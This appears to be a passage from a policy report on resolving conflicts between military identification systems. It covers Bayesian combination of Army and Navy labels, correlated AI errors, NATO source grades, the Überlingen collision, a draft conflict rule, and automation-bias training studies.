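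Time pressure could make people more inclined to trust systems that agree, because comparing two labels is faster than examining the evidence behind them. That is a reasonable expectation, but nobody has tested it with two military systems. The tendency appeared in tasks as different as judging incomes and pricing cars, so trained crews will probably show some of it too. But a crew that has often seen two systems make the same mistake may trust their agreement much less than a volunteer who has used both for twenty minutes.

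## Calculating how much each output should count

A staff that knows how often each of its systems is wrong can calculate how much a pair of conflicting labels should change its estimate. It can do this with Bayes' rule, which revises a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

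For two outputs about one aircraft, the rule is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of output 1 × likelihood ratio of output 2

The prior odds are the odds that the aircraft is hostile before anyone looks at either label. They depend on how common hostile aircraft are among tracks of that kind. A likelihood ratio is the rate at which a system gives a label to hostile aircraft, divided by the rate at which it gives the same label to friendly ones. A ratio above one raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile, a ratio below one lowers them, and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the outputs are independent, meaning that one system's label doesn't help predict the other's among hostile aircraft or among friendly ones.

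### Systems A and B

In this example, all the figures are invented, and 2% of the tracks near the port are hostile. System A, the Army system familiar to the captain, labels 95% of hostile aircraft and 5% of friendly aircraft as hostile. System B, the Navy system, labels 90% of friendly aircraft and 10% of hostile aircraft as friendly. System A has labeled the approaching aircraft hostile, and System B has labeled it friendly.

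- Prior odds: 2 ÷ 98 = 1/49
- Ratio for A's "hostile": 95 ÷ 5 = 19
- Ratio for B's "friendly": 10 ÷ 90 = 1/9
- A alone: 1/49 × 19 = 0.388, a 27.9% chance of a hostile
- A and B: 1/49 × 19 × 1/9 = 0.043, a 4.1% chance

Counting aircraft gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 aircraft, 200 are hostile and 9,800 are friendly. A labels 190 of the hostiles and 490 of the friendlies as hostile, so 190 of its 680 warnings are correct. B labels 19 of those 190 hostiles and 441 of the 490 friendlies as friendly. The captain's aircraft is one of these 460 conflicts, 19 of which involve hostile aircraft.

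A is the more accurate system here, and the two labels together raise the chance of a hostile from 2% to 4.1%. But a captain who sides with A because it is more accurate will be wrong in 441 of the 460 conflicts.

### The firing threshold

Whether 4.1% is low enough to hold fire depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the commander judges that letting a hostile aircraft through is four times as bad as shooting down a friendly one. If the probability that the aircraft is hostile is p, the expected harm is 4p from holding fire and 1 − p from firing. These are equal when p is 20%, so the captain should advise firing above 20% and holding fire below it.

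System A alone gives 27.9%, above the threshold, while the two systems together give 4.1%, well below it. Ignoring B therefore reverses the decision. Treating a missed hostile as four times as bad as a lost friend is a value judgement, but any factor between about 2.6 and 23 produces the same reversal.

Over the 10,000 tracks, a crew that fired on all of A's warnings would shoot at 490 friendly aircraft and miss 10 hostile ones. If it fired only when both labels were "hostile", it would shoot at 49 friendlies and miss 29 hostiles. If each missed hostile counts as much as four friendlies shot at, the weighted total falls from 530 to 165. However, 19 more hostiles get through, and a commander who finds that unacceptable should openly change the weight given to missed hostiles rather than let the crew ignore B.

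The threshold also assumes that the only choices are to fire now or let the aircraft pass. If there is time for another IFF challenge, waiting may be better than either.

### How common hostile aircraft are

If half of all tracks are hostile, the prior odds are 1, and the same two labels give posterior odds of 19/9, or a 67.9% probability that the track is hostile. The captain should then advise firing. With these systems and this threshold, the advice changes to firing when hostile aircraft make up more than about 10.6% of tracks.

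In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, the prior was far from one half. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. It called this a ratio of 4,000 to 1, though exact division gives about 4,600 to 1. At 4,600 to 1, a "hostile" label from a system like A would be right about once in 240 times. To reach the 20% threshold, a system that caught 95% of the missiles could mislabel no more than about one friendly flight in 1,200.

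Patriot did much better than that, partly because ballistic missiles fly differently from aircraft. Its batteries fired at two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, an error rate that would look excellent in a test report. But the Board describes eleven targets, nine missiles and two friendly jets, so nearly a fifth of the targets were friendly.

The count of nine covers only the missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. According to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), the Army's study documented 23 Iraqi launches, which would make the ratio about 1,800 to 1. One sortie could also produce several tracks, because several batteries could watch the same flight. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. The ratio is also an average over 30 days, and the odds were quite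 different during the few minutes when a missile was in the air.

The Army had assumed a much higher prior probability of missile attack. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army deployed the batteries expecting heavy missile fire.

Choosing the right prior is the hardest part of the calculation. The aircraft the captain is assessing is descending towards the port and matches no scheduled flight, so the share of hostiles among all tracks is too low a prior. If 10% of unscheduled, descending aircraft are hostile, the conflicting labels give a 19.0% probability that this one is hostile, just under the threshold. But if A's software already uses the schedule and the descent to choose its label, she would be counting the same evidence twice. She would then need A's error rates for unscheduled, descending aircraft, which are probably worse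 than its average.

### System C and shared errors

Suppose a third system, C, also labels the aircraft hostile. C has no sensor of its own and only relays A's track, so it displays "hostile" whenever A does, whether A is right or wrong. Once the staff know A's label, C's ratio is therefore 1, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile stays at 4.1%. If the staff instead gave C the same ratio as A and multiplied again, they would get odds of 0.043 × 19, or 0.82, which is a 45.0% chance, and they would advise firing.

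Most real cases lie between a relay and an independent source. Suppose C has its own software but uses A's radar, and it repeats 97% of A's correct warnings and half of its false alarms. C's ratio, given A's warning, is 97 ÷ 50, or 1.94, and the chance rises to 7.7%. To find this ratio, testers have to run both systems on the same aircraft and record which errors they share, because separate tests don't measure the overlap.

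**Shared sensors** are the easiest cause to trace. If two systems take IFF replies from one ship's receiver and the receiver misses a reply, both will wrongly show that the aircraft did not answer. A wiring diagram can reveal the shared receiver before the operation starts.

**Shared data** are harder to spot, because the same item can reach a headquarters by several routes. NATO's *AJP-2.1*, the alliance's doctrine for intelligence procedures, warns of "circular reporting", which can arise when several units retransmit a report from one source. The Army and Navy systems might each hold a database entry that came from the same informant two years ago. The staff can notice the shared source only if every item has a record of its origin.

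**Shared AI models** can produce the same errors in systems that have no connection to each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them. A staff therefore cannot assume that models from different companies are independent sources.

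These were language models answering exam questions, and a classifier of radar tracks may behave differently. The measure also does not transfer directly to a task with only two possible labels, because two systems that are both wrong about an aircraft will always agree. A joint command therefore needs to know how often both are wrong about the same aircraft.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper offers overlapping training data as one possible explanation. Some correlation would appear even among forecasters with no shared flaw, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Still, if an Army staff using Gemini and a Navy staff using ChatGPT get forecasts that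 agree, the finding is a reason to give the second forecast much less than full weight.

### When error rates are unknown or change

Real staffs rarely have figures as firm as those for A and B, because exercises include few hostile aircraft and an enemy will try to look friendly. Even if B correctly labels all 20 hostile drones in a trial, its true error rate could still be 14%, since a system with that error rate would label all 20 correctly about one time in twenty.

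The staff can use a range for each error rate instead of a single number. Suppose A mislabels between 2% and 10% of friendly aircraft, and B mislabels between 5% and 30% of hostile ones. The chance that the aircraft is hostile then runs from 1.1% to 24.4%, which is mostly below the 20% threshold but extends above it. Raising only A's ratio to its limit gives 9.7%, and raising only B's gives 11.4%, so better test data on either system would settle the decision if it confirmed the original figure. If the whole range had been below 20%, the staff would not have needed the exact rates.

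Error rates also change during an operation. Suppose hostile aircraft never send a valid IFF reply and 2% of friendly ones fail to. A hostile aircraft is then 50 times as likely as a friendly one to send no valid reply, so a missing reply raises a 2% prior probability that the aircraft is hostile to about 50%. If half of all friendly replies get lost, the ratio falls to 2 and a missing reply raises the probability only to 3.9%. Patriot crews had reason to expect many lost replies. The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF mode used in 2003 performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

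Crews therefore need health checks, which are quick tests during the watch of whether each system still works as it did in trials. Checking a system against aircraft known to be friendly will show whether it has begun to label friends hostile. But if B has failed and labels everything friendly, it will pass every such check, even though its ratio is now 1 and the captain's aircraft is back at 27.9%. To catch that fault, technicians have to feed in a simulated hostile track and see whether B labels it hostile.

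A single percentage can also hide how little evidence supports it. A 50% chance that a contact is hostile may come from strong evidence on both sides or from no evidence at all. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* notes that evidence in combat is often sparse and argues that software should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the user. The transferable belief model does this by letting some belief stay uncommitted between "hostile" and "friendly". An operator who saw a large uncommitted share would know to look for more evidence.

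### Letter and number grades

Intelligence staffs have a much older way to deal with sources whose error rates nobody has measured. Under NATO's system, an evaluator gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. (The letters have nothing to do with systems A, B and C.)

The letters rate the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with B for "usually reliable" and C for "fairly reliable". The numbers rate the content from 1 (fully believed by the evaluator) to 5 (improbable). An evaluator with no basis for a judgment gives an F or a 6.

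The evaluator should take a sensor's known accuracy into account and judge the two grades independently. These grades follow a ratification draft, and a standards catalogue now lists NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016) as inactive, so staff should check the current wording. In older definitions reproduced by Dragos, F is for a source that nobody has used before. A classifier that received a major update last week arguably belongs in that grade until someone has tested it.

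Readers interpret the words differently. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains on an intelligence course to turn the grades into probabilities that a report was true. "Usually reliable" averaged 73%. "Fairly reliable" averaged 57%, but individual answers ranged from 40% to 80%.

Samet also gave the captains one of a report's two grades and asked how likely each value of the other was. Only ten of the 37 treated the two as independent, although the Army manual told them to. The rest expected a good source to go with a credible report. Evaluators had done much the same in an earlier Army exercise that Samet describes, where 87% of the graded reports had matching grades, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. When the grades conflicted, the captains gave more weight to the number. They thought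 a report graded E1 was about 75% likely to be true, and one graded A5 only about 38%. In that version of the scale, a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", so a report could have received the top grade because a relay like system C repeated it.

The captains were working on paper without sensors, but the grades would be hard to use in the odds calculation even if everyone read them alike. A reliability letter covers all of a source's outputs together. System A labels 95% of aircraft correctly and would probably earn a B or better, yet 72% of its "hostile" labels are wrong when hostiles are rare. The evaluator assigns the credibility number after comparing the report with everything else known, so multiplying it by a prior would count that knowledge twice. Samet suggested replacing both grades with one numerical likelihood that the report is true, which would at least remove the ambiguous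 wording. For a tested sensor, the two error rates are more useful than any grade, and the grades are better suited to sources without a test record, such as an informant.

### Who should do the arithmetic, and when

Integrated systems can do the multiplication themselves. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes software that converts each sensor's declaration into a set of likelihoods before combining them. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), a standard since replaced by a later edition, includes a chapter on dependencies between sources. When the systems are not integrated, people have to do this work, and it is better done beforehand than in the minute the captain has to decide.

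None of the inputs is on the operator's screens. The error rates are in test records, the share of hostiles is an intelligence estimate, and the commander decides how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Under stress, she could easily divide the wrong way round, and the calculation would take time she needs to call the ship. A planning staff can work through the combinations days earlier and have someone check them. For systems A and B, the chances of a hostile are as follows.

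| Labels | 2% of tracks hostile | 10% hostile | 50% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile, nothing usable from B | 27.9% | 67.9% | 95.0% |
| A hostile, B friendly | 4.1% | 19.0% | 67.9% |
| A friendly, B hostile | 1.0% | 5.0% | 32.1% |
| Both hostile | 77.7% | 95.0% | 99.4% |

Planners can turn such results into orders, and instructors can use them to show operators which facts change the answer. With 2% of tracks hostile, the captain's decision depends on whether B's label is still usable. If the ship has followed the aircraft since its IFF reply, the second row applies and the captain should advise holding fire. If the ship lost the aircraft and it is unclear which one replied, the first row applies, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above the threshold.

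## Writing the rule for conflicting outputs

The captain at the port needs an instruction short enough to remember, because she won't have time to look it up. A conflict rule is a written instruction on which output an operator should follow, or what to do first, when outputs conflict. Official guidance on military AI covers human judgment and training at length but contains very little about this choice.

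### What official guidance covers

US joint doctrine has a rule for conflicts between documents. Joint publications, the doctrine manuals that apply to all the services, have long carried a preface under which they prevail over service manuals that contradict them. Commanders must follow the joint text unless they judge that exceptional circumstances justify a departure. No public joint publication appears to contain a similar rule for conflicting AI outputs. Commands may have such rules in unpublished orders, and the identity procedures for data links cover part of the problem for tracks. The Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1, on AI, in April 2025, but services use such notes to work out ideas before they become settled doctrine.

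The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, is about weapons. It requires engineers to design them so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive has little bearing on software that only ranks targets for a planner, because such software is not a weapon. Even a weapon's operator could not use that phrase to decide which of two conflicting labels to believe.

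The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new text, so it is unclear whether it met the deadline. The memorandum contains no instruction for conflicting outputs, but it requires testing to ensure that AI systems are reliable and interoperable, and it orders the defence and intelligence agencies to begin sharing AI data and models. More sharing should remove some accidental disagreements, although systems built on the same model may make the same errors.

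The closest guidance is in the Pentagon's joint publication on targeting, which was revised in April 2026 but not made public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes the publication's warning that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The publication also proposes using AI to verify target data by comparing data from several platforms. The report mentions no instruction for what a staff should do if the data conflict. Commanders remain responsible for priorities and timing whatever tool they use, and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking or "proactive communications", which would include a call to the ship.

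Allied guidance is just as general. The Cove, a professional-education website of the Australian Army, sets the American wording beside the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" from Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 rules on dependable AI. A coalition staff could satisfy both standards and still disagree about who decides between two labels. NATO's principles for responsible use of AI include governability, which covers suitable interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Being able to switch off a system helps when it is plainly broken, but the captain doesn't know which of her systems is wrong.

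More than 50 states have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand each system's capabilities and limits, partly to reduce automation bias. An officer could meet that standard on both the Army system and the Navy system without learning what to do when the two systems disagree.

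Local commands therefore have to write the rule themselves, at least for now. The Cove article ends with five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet include any. For air defence in a US joint force, the natural place for such a rule is the area air defence plan, where one commander tells every service how to identify aircraft and who may order an engagement. The rule also has to reach everyone who may fire. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, some units had not received the air wing's air defence plan.

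### Überlingen and the rule for pilots

Civil aviation had to write a rule of this kind after a collision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing carrying two crew were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller in Zurich who was responsible for both noticed the danger late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev to descend.

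Seven seconds later, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board each aircraft, called for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend on the controller's order. Their copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the controller repeated his order and they kept descending. The two aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people died.

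In 2004, Germany's air accident investigators named two immediate causes, the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow his instruction rather than TCAS. Among the deeper causes, they found that the international regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, as were the national rules and company manuals based on them. A passage in the Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions and the crew's lookout as the main protection against a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid, so each crew could cite an authority for what it did. The Swiss air traffic company had also for years tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night while the other rested.

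A near miss in January 2001 had been a warning. A Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb, and narrowly missed another of the airline's jets. The last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, made explicit that a pilot who receives a TCAS order to climb or descend must follow it at once, even if a controller has ordered something else, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception is when obeying would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS. The pilot tells the controller as soon as workload allows. The controller then does not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

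This fixed priority works largely because the TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate with each other. When one selects a climb, the other selects a descent, so the aircraft will move apart if both crews obey. A controller's orders are not part of that coordination. If one crew follows the controller while the other correctly follows TCAS, both aircraft can end up climbing or descending together and collide, as happened at Überlingen.

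The timing also favours TCAS. It calls for a manoeuvre only when a collision may be less than a minute away, by which point the controller's normal methods have usually failed. It measures the other aircraft's position about once a second, while a controller's radar picture refreshes more slowly and spoken instructions take time. A mistaken TCAS order usually does little harm, since an unnecessary climb changes the aircraft's height by a few hundred feet and causes some discomfort.

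A joint command has few of these advantages. The Army and Navy systems at the port do not coordinate their labels, neither always has the more recent data, and following the wrong one can kill a friendly crew. TCAS also has no enemy trying to deceive it. An adversary who learned that US forces always trusted one system would concentrate on deceiving that system.

The need for everyone to have the same rule does carry over. Suppose an Army battery and a Navy ship can both reach the approaching aircraft, and each service tells its crews to trust their own equipment. The battery fires while the ship holds fire, even though both crews have followed their instructions.

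### Five kinds of rule

A command has five basic choices when systems disagree. It can rank the systems permanently, vary the ranking with conditions, require the safer action until someone resolves the conflict, send the conflict to a named person, or let the operator decide.

| Rule | Time it needs | Errors it invites | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Almost none | Repeats every error of the preferred system, and an enemy can exploit it | One source is clearly better in conflicts, or several crews must act alike |
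| Priority by condition | Seconds, if the condition is on the screen | Operators misread the condition or don't know that it has changed | One or two visible facts decide which source is better |
| Safer action until resolved | None to begin, then as long as the situation allows | Hostile aircraft get through, or staffs never resolve the conflict | One mistake is much worse or harder to reverse than the other |
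| Referral to a named person | From under a minute to hours | The person is unreachable, overloaded or less well informed | Planned strikes, supply plans and other slow decisions |
| Free judgment | Whatever the operator takes | Default trust, and different answers from different crews | Situations that nobody foresaw |

The invented systems from the earlier calculation give a sense of how much the choice can matter. A is the more accurate of the two. With 2% of aircraft hostile, they disagree about 1,400 aircraft out of 10,000, of which 28 are actually hostile. A labels 460 of the 1,400 "hostile", and B labels the other 940 "hostile". If nobody can get more information, and a missed hostile counts as much as four friendlies fired at, the results are as follows.

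| What crews do in every conflict | Friendlies fired at | Hostiles missed | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 441 | 9 | 477 |
| Follow B | 931 | 19 | 1,007 |
| Each service follows its own system, and both can fire | 1,372 | 0 | 1,372 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 28 | 112 |

The worst result comes from letting each service follow its own system. When the two systems disagree about an aircraft, one labels it "hostile", and the crew following that system fires. One crew or the other would therefore fire at every disputed aircraft, and 98% of those are friendly. This would happen even if neither crew were reckless, as long as each trusted its familiar system by default.

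Holding fire does best here because hostile aircraft are rare. If half of all aircraft were hostile, holding fire in every conflict would have the highest weighted total of the four rules, 2,800, while following A would have 1,125. A rule that is sensible in a quiet week can therefore be dangerous during an attack, so the commander has to say when to switch rules.

The safer-action rule also requires calls and fresh IFF challenges while crews hold fire, because the delay gains nothing if nobody makes the call. If these checks correctly resolved three-quarters of the conflicts in time, crews would miss seven hostiles instead of 28.

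Priority by condition can do better than either fixed ranking because it lets crews use the Navy's label when it is sound and ignore it when it isn't. The condition must be something the operator can find out, as in "Follow the friendly label if the ship confirms continuous tracking." "Follow the system with the more reliable IFF" would not have helped the watch on Gettysburg, who did not know that their IFF was faulty. The rule also needs few conditions, since even three yes-or-no conditions produce eight combinations, which is too many for most people to recall under stress.

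Referring a conflict to a decision-maker works only if the operator can reach that person. On the night of the Überlingen collision, controllers in the German city of Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging and repeatedly tried to telephone Zurich. The calls did not get through because technicians had taken Zurich's main telephone system out of service for maintenance. A referral rule therefore needs a named deputy, a second means of contact and a default action for when neither works.

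Where a command has written no rule, operators use their own judgment. The one real merit of this is that a good operator can notice when a case differs from the situations the rule writers imagined. But the Vincennes crew and both crews at Überlingen used judgment too. Free judgment is better used as an exception, with the operator briefly stating why she is departing from the rule.

### One minute and ten hours

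Fixed priority is the fastest rule for the captain, who has about a minute. But if it favours the Army system, she will advise the commander to fire, and if the invented figures are roughly right, the target will usually be a friend. Referring the conflict to a distant headquarters would take too long. The best rule is a combination in which she advises holding fire while someone sends another IFF challenge, and she calls the ship with one question whose answer determines whether the Navy's label counts.

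The rule also has to cover a ship that doesn't answer. The earlier figures gave a 4.1% chance of a hostile if the Navy's label is usable and 27.9% if it is worthless. If q is the chance that the label is usable, the overall chance of a hostile is:

q × 4.1% + (1 − q) × 27.9%

This falls below the commander's 20% threshold for firing when q is more than about one third. So silence from the ship should leave the order to hold fire in place if planners believe that ships usually keep track of the aircraft they have identified, and should lift it if ships in that area lose most of their tracks. Planners can settle this days in advance, which is a much better time to do it.

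No rule of this kind can remove a crew's right to defend itself. US rules of engagement preserve a commander's right and duty of self-defence against a hostile act or a clear intention to commit one. If the aircraft releases a weapon, the conflict between the labels no longer matters. This exception is similar to the one that lets pilots disobey TCAS when obeying it would endanger their aircraft. But it needs careful wording, because the Vincennes crew believed that an airliner was attacking them.

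Now suppose the same command is planning a strike that will take off in ten hours. The Army's planning tool identifies a building as an enemy command post, based on three-week-old photographs of military vehicles outside it. The Navy's tool lists the building as a clinic, based on a two-year-old health register. A rule that ranked newer evidence first would select the Army's answer, but vehicles parked outside a clinic don't make it a command post, and the register may still be correct. With ten hours until takeoff, the staff doesn't need the few minutes that fixed priority would save.

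It is safer to take the building off the strike list and keep watching it, although the enemy may get another day's use from it if it is a command post. This is consistent with the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, under which forces are to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. The staff can then give fresh images to an analyst who has seen neither tool's answer, as in the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues tested on existing data. The officer with authority to approve the target receives the analyst's view, both outputs and the age of the evidence behind them.

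This referral needs a deadline too. If the staff must finalize the strike list four hours before take-off, it has six hours to resolve the conflict, and a building whose identity is still in doubt stays off the list until the next planning cycle. Without that default, the staff could add the building simply because of pressure to fill the list.

### The argument for speed

Many defence officials would see any extra check as a mistake. The Navy's 2026 AI strategy ranks slowness as the greater risk, The Decoder reported. The June memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September directive from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth tells commanders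 to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system.

There are good reasons for speed. Every extra approval keeps troops waiting for equipment that might protect them. In combat, a jet flying at 250 metres per second comes 3.75 kilometres closer during a 15-second call. There may be no time for a call when the threat is a ballistic missile, so a conflict check that requires one should not apply to such missiles. According to the revised targeting publication, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

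However, these documents mostly concern how fast the Pentagon buys and approves AI. A command can adopt a new system this month and still tell its operators to make one call when that system contradicts another. The counter-drone directive leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Some of its principles would suit a conflict rule, since it assigns each approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation.

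AI also frees time that staffs could spend on checks. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, while humans always make the final decision to shoot. It also reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. If a tool cuts a six-hour task to one minute, a staff that adds a ten-minute check still finishes more than 30 times faster than before.

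The total time needed for checks depends on how often systems disagree. At the pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, there would be 17 checks a day if systems disagreed on one target in 20. At ten minutes each, they would take one analyst just under three hours. If systems disagreed on half the targets, the checks would take 28 hours of work a day. The staff would then have good reason to stop and repair its tools, because at least one answer in each conflict would be wrong or unusable.

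The strongest argument for speed applies to systems that act before a person does. The new targeting publication envisages AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who only monitors may not notice a conflict in time, so engineers would have to build the rule into the software. A simple rule would suspend automatic firing at any aircraft that another system labels friendly. Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 shows the danger of operating without that safeguard. But the software rule has the same weakness as the written one, because someone has to decide in advance what happens when the other system gives no output.

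### Who keeps the rule up to date

A conflict rule can go out of date as soon as a developer updates one of the systems, because the update may change the error rates behind the ranking. Someone therefore has to monitor the systems after they enter service. An audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, gives reasons to doubt that the Pentagon is ready to do this. The audit, published on 14 October 2026, covered ten of more than 300 AI projects.

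Officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which call for monitoring. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects cannot represent 300. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo rather than a formal department instruction, so project teams have some room to treat them as advice.

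The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which could help write the rule, had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. A working council that brings the department's components together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter.

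The council matters more to a joint command than the staffing figures do. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that auditors warned the department might be unable to resolve problems such as inconsistent interpretations of its AI guidance unless the council had a charter. Inconsistent interpretations of guidance also contributed to the Überlingen collision. The Pentagon agreed with both of the audit's recommendations, to charter the council and to address the division's staffing needs.

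A joint command's rule should list the software versions it covers and carry an expiry date, because the command can't rely on a central office of three people to tell it that a classifier has changed. When either service installs an update, the rule should revert to the safer action until someone has tested the new version against the other system.

### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration that does not come from any doctrine, and no command has tested it. It assumes that hostile aircraft are rare and that ships usually keep the tracks they have identified. The version for planned targets has the same six parts but allows more time for each.

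| Part | Approaching aircraft | Planned target |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One system labels an aircraft hostile and another labels it friendly | Two tools disagree about what a building is used for |
| First check | Send a new IFF challenge. Ask the unit behind the friendly label: "Same aircraft, and tracked continuously since its reply?" | Confirm the coordinates, then find the source and date of the evidence for each answer |
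| Interim action | Hold fire, keep weapons ready and warn the aircraft by radio. Self-defence against a hostile act overrides this | Take the building off the strike list and keep it under observation |
| Deciding authority | The commander authorised to order engagements in the port's sector, or a named deputy | The officer authorised to approve the target, after an independent analyst's view |
| Time limit | 20 seconds before the aircraft can release a weapon. If no answer has come, continue to hold fire | Four hours before take-off. If the conflict remains, leave the building off |
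| Record | Both labels and their age, the answer to the call, the action taken and, later, the correct label | Both answers and their sources, the decision and the reason for it |

If the answer from the ship is "yes", the friendly label counts and the commander holds fire. If it is "no", the captain treats the friendly label as missing and the commander follows the standing orders for an aircraft that only one system has labelled hostile. An operator who departs from the rule states her reason aloud, and someone records it.

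The captain would have 40 seconds for the first check. She might spend 10 noticing the conflict and having someone send the challenge, and 15 on the call, leaving 15 for a slow answer or a second attempt. The commander would then have the last 20 seconds to decide. These times are guesses. A crew that needs 30 seconds to reach the ship would have to start the check when the aircraft was farther away.

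## Training operators to choose between systems

The rule for the port gives the captain 40 seconds to notice that the screens disagree, check with the ship whether it has tracked the aircraft continuously, and, if it has, give up the label she has trusted for six years. Explaining automation bias to her beforehand would probably help a little, as it did with Skitka's students. There is better evidence for training in which operators choose between systems, make mistakes, and are then told they were wrong.

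### Experiencing a failure

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, led by the psychologist Dietrich Manzey, compared experiencing a failure with hearing about one. Participants ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click to see each reading while doing two other tasks.

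Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), warned all 23 of their engineering students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter went over their detection record with them after each session. For the rest, it caught all ten. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth without any sign. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. (The groups were tiny, so these percentages seem to stand for eight people out of ten and two out of eleven.)

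When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the gap had almost closed, at 22% against 18%. The warned students had learned from one failure during the test what the others learned in training. At the port, that first failure could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure, though. At the end of the test the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with similar rates in both groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe their earlier experiment, which exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful while the aid was silent. So a captain who has seen the Navy system drop tracks may still accept its labels without question. Instructors need to stage each kind of failure separately, including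 a missing track, an old label and a wrong one.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), repeated the comparison for wrong diagnoses with 88 students who had all first passed a test of finding faults without the aid. The researchers told everyone to cross-check. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the aid then gave five or 20 correct ones before failing again. At that last failure, nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed it, compared with two of the 44 who had.

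The number of correct diagnoses after the early failure made no significant difference. However, the two students who erred despite an early failure had both seen 20 correct diagnoses since then. Two students are too few to show that the lesson wears off, but their errors are a reason to repeat it. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through a month without practice.

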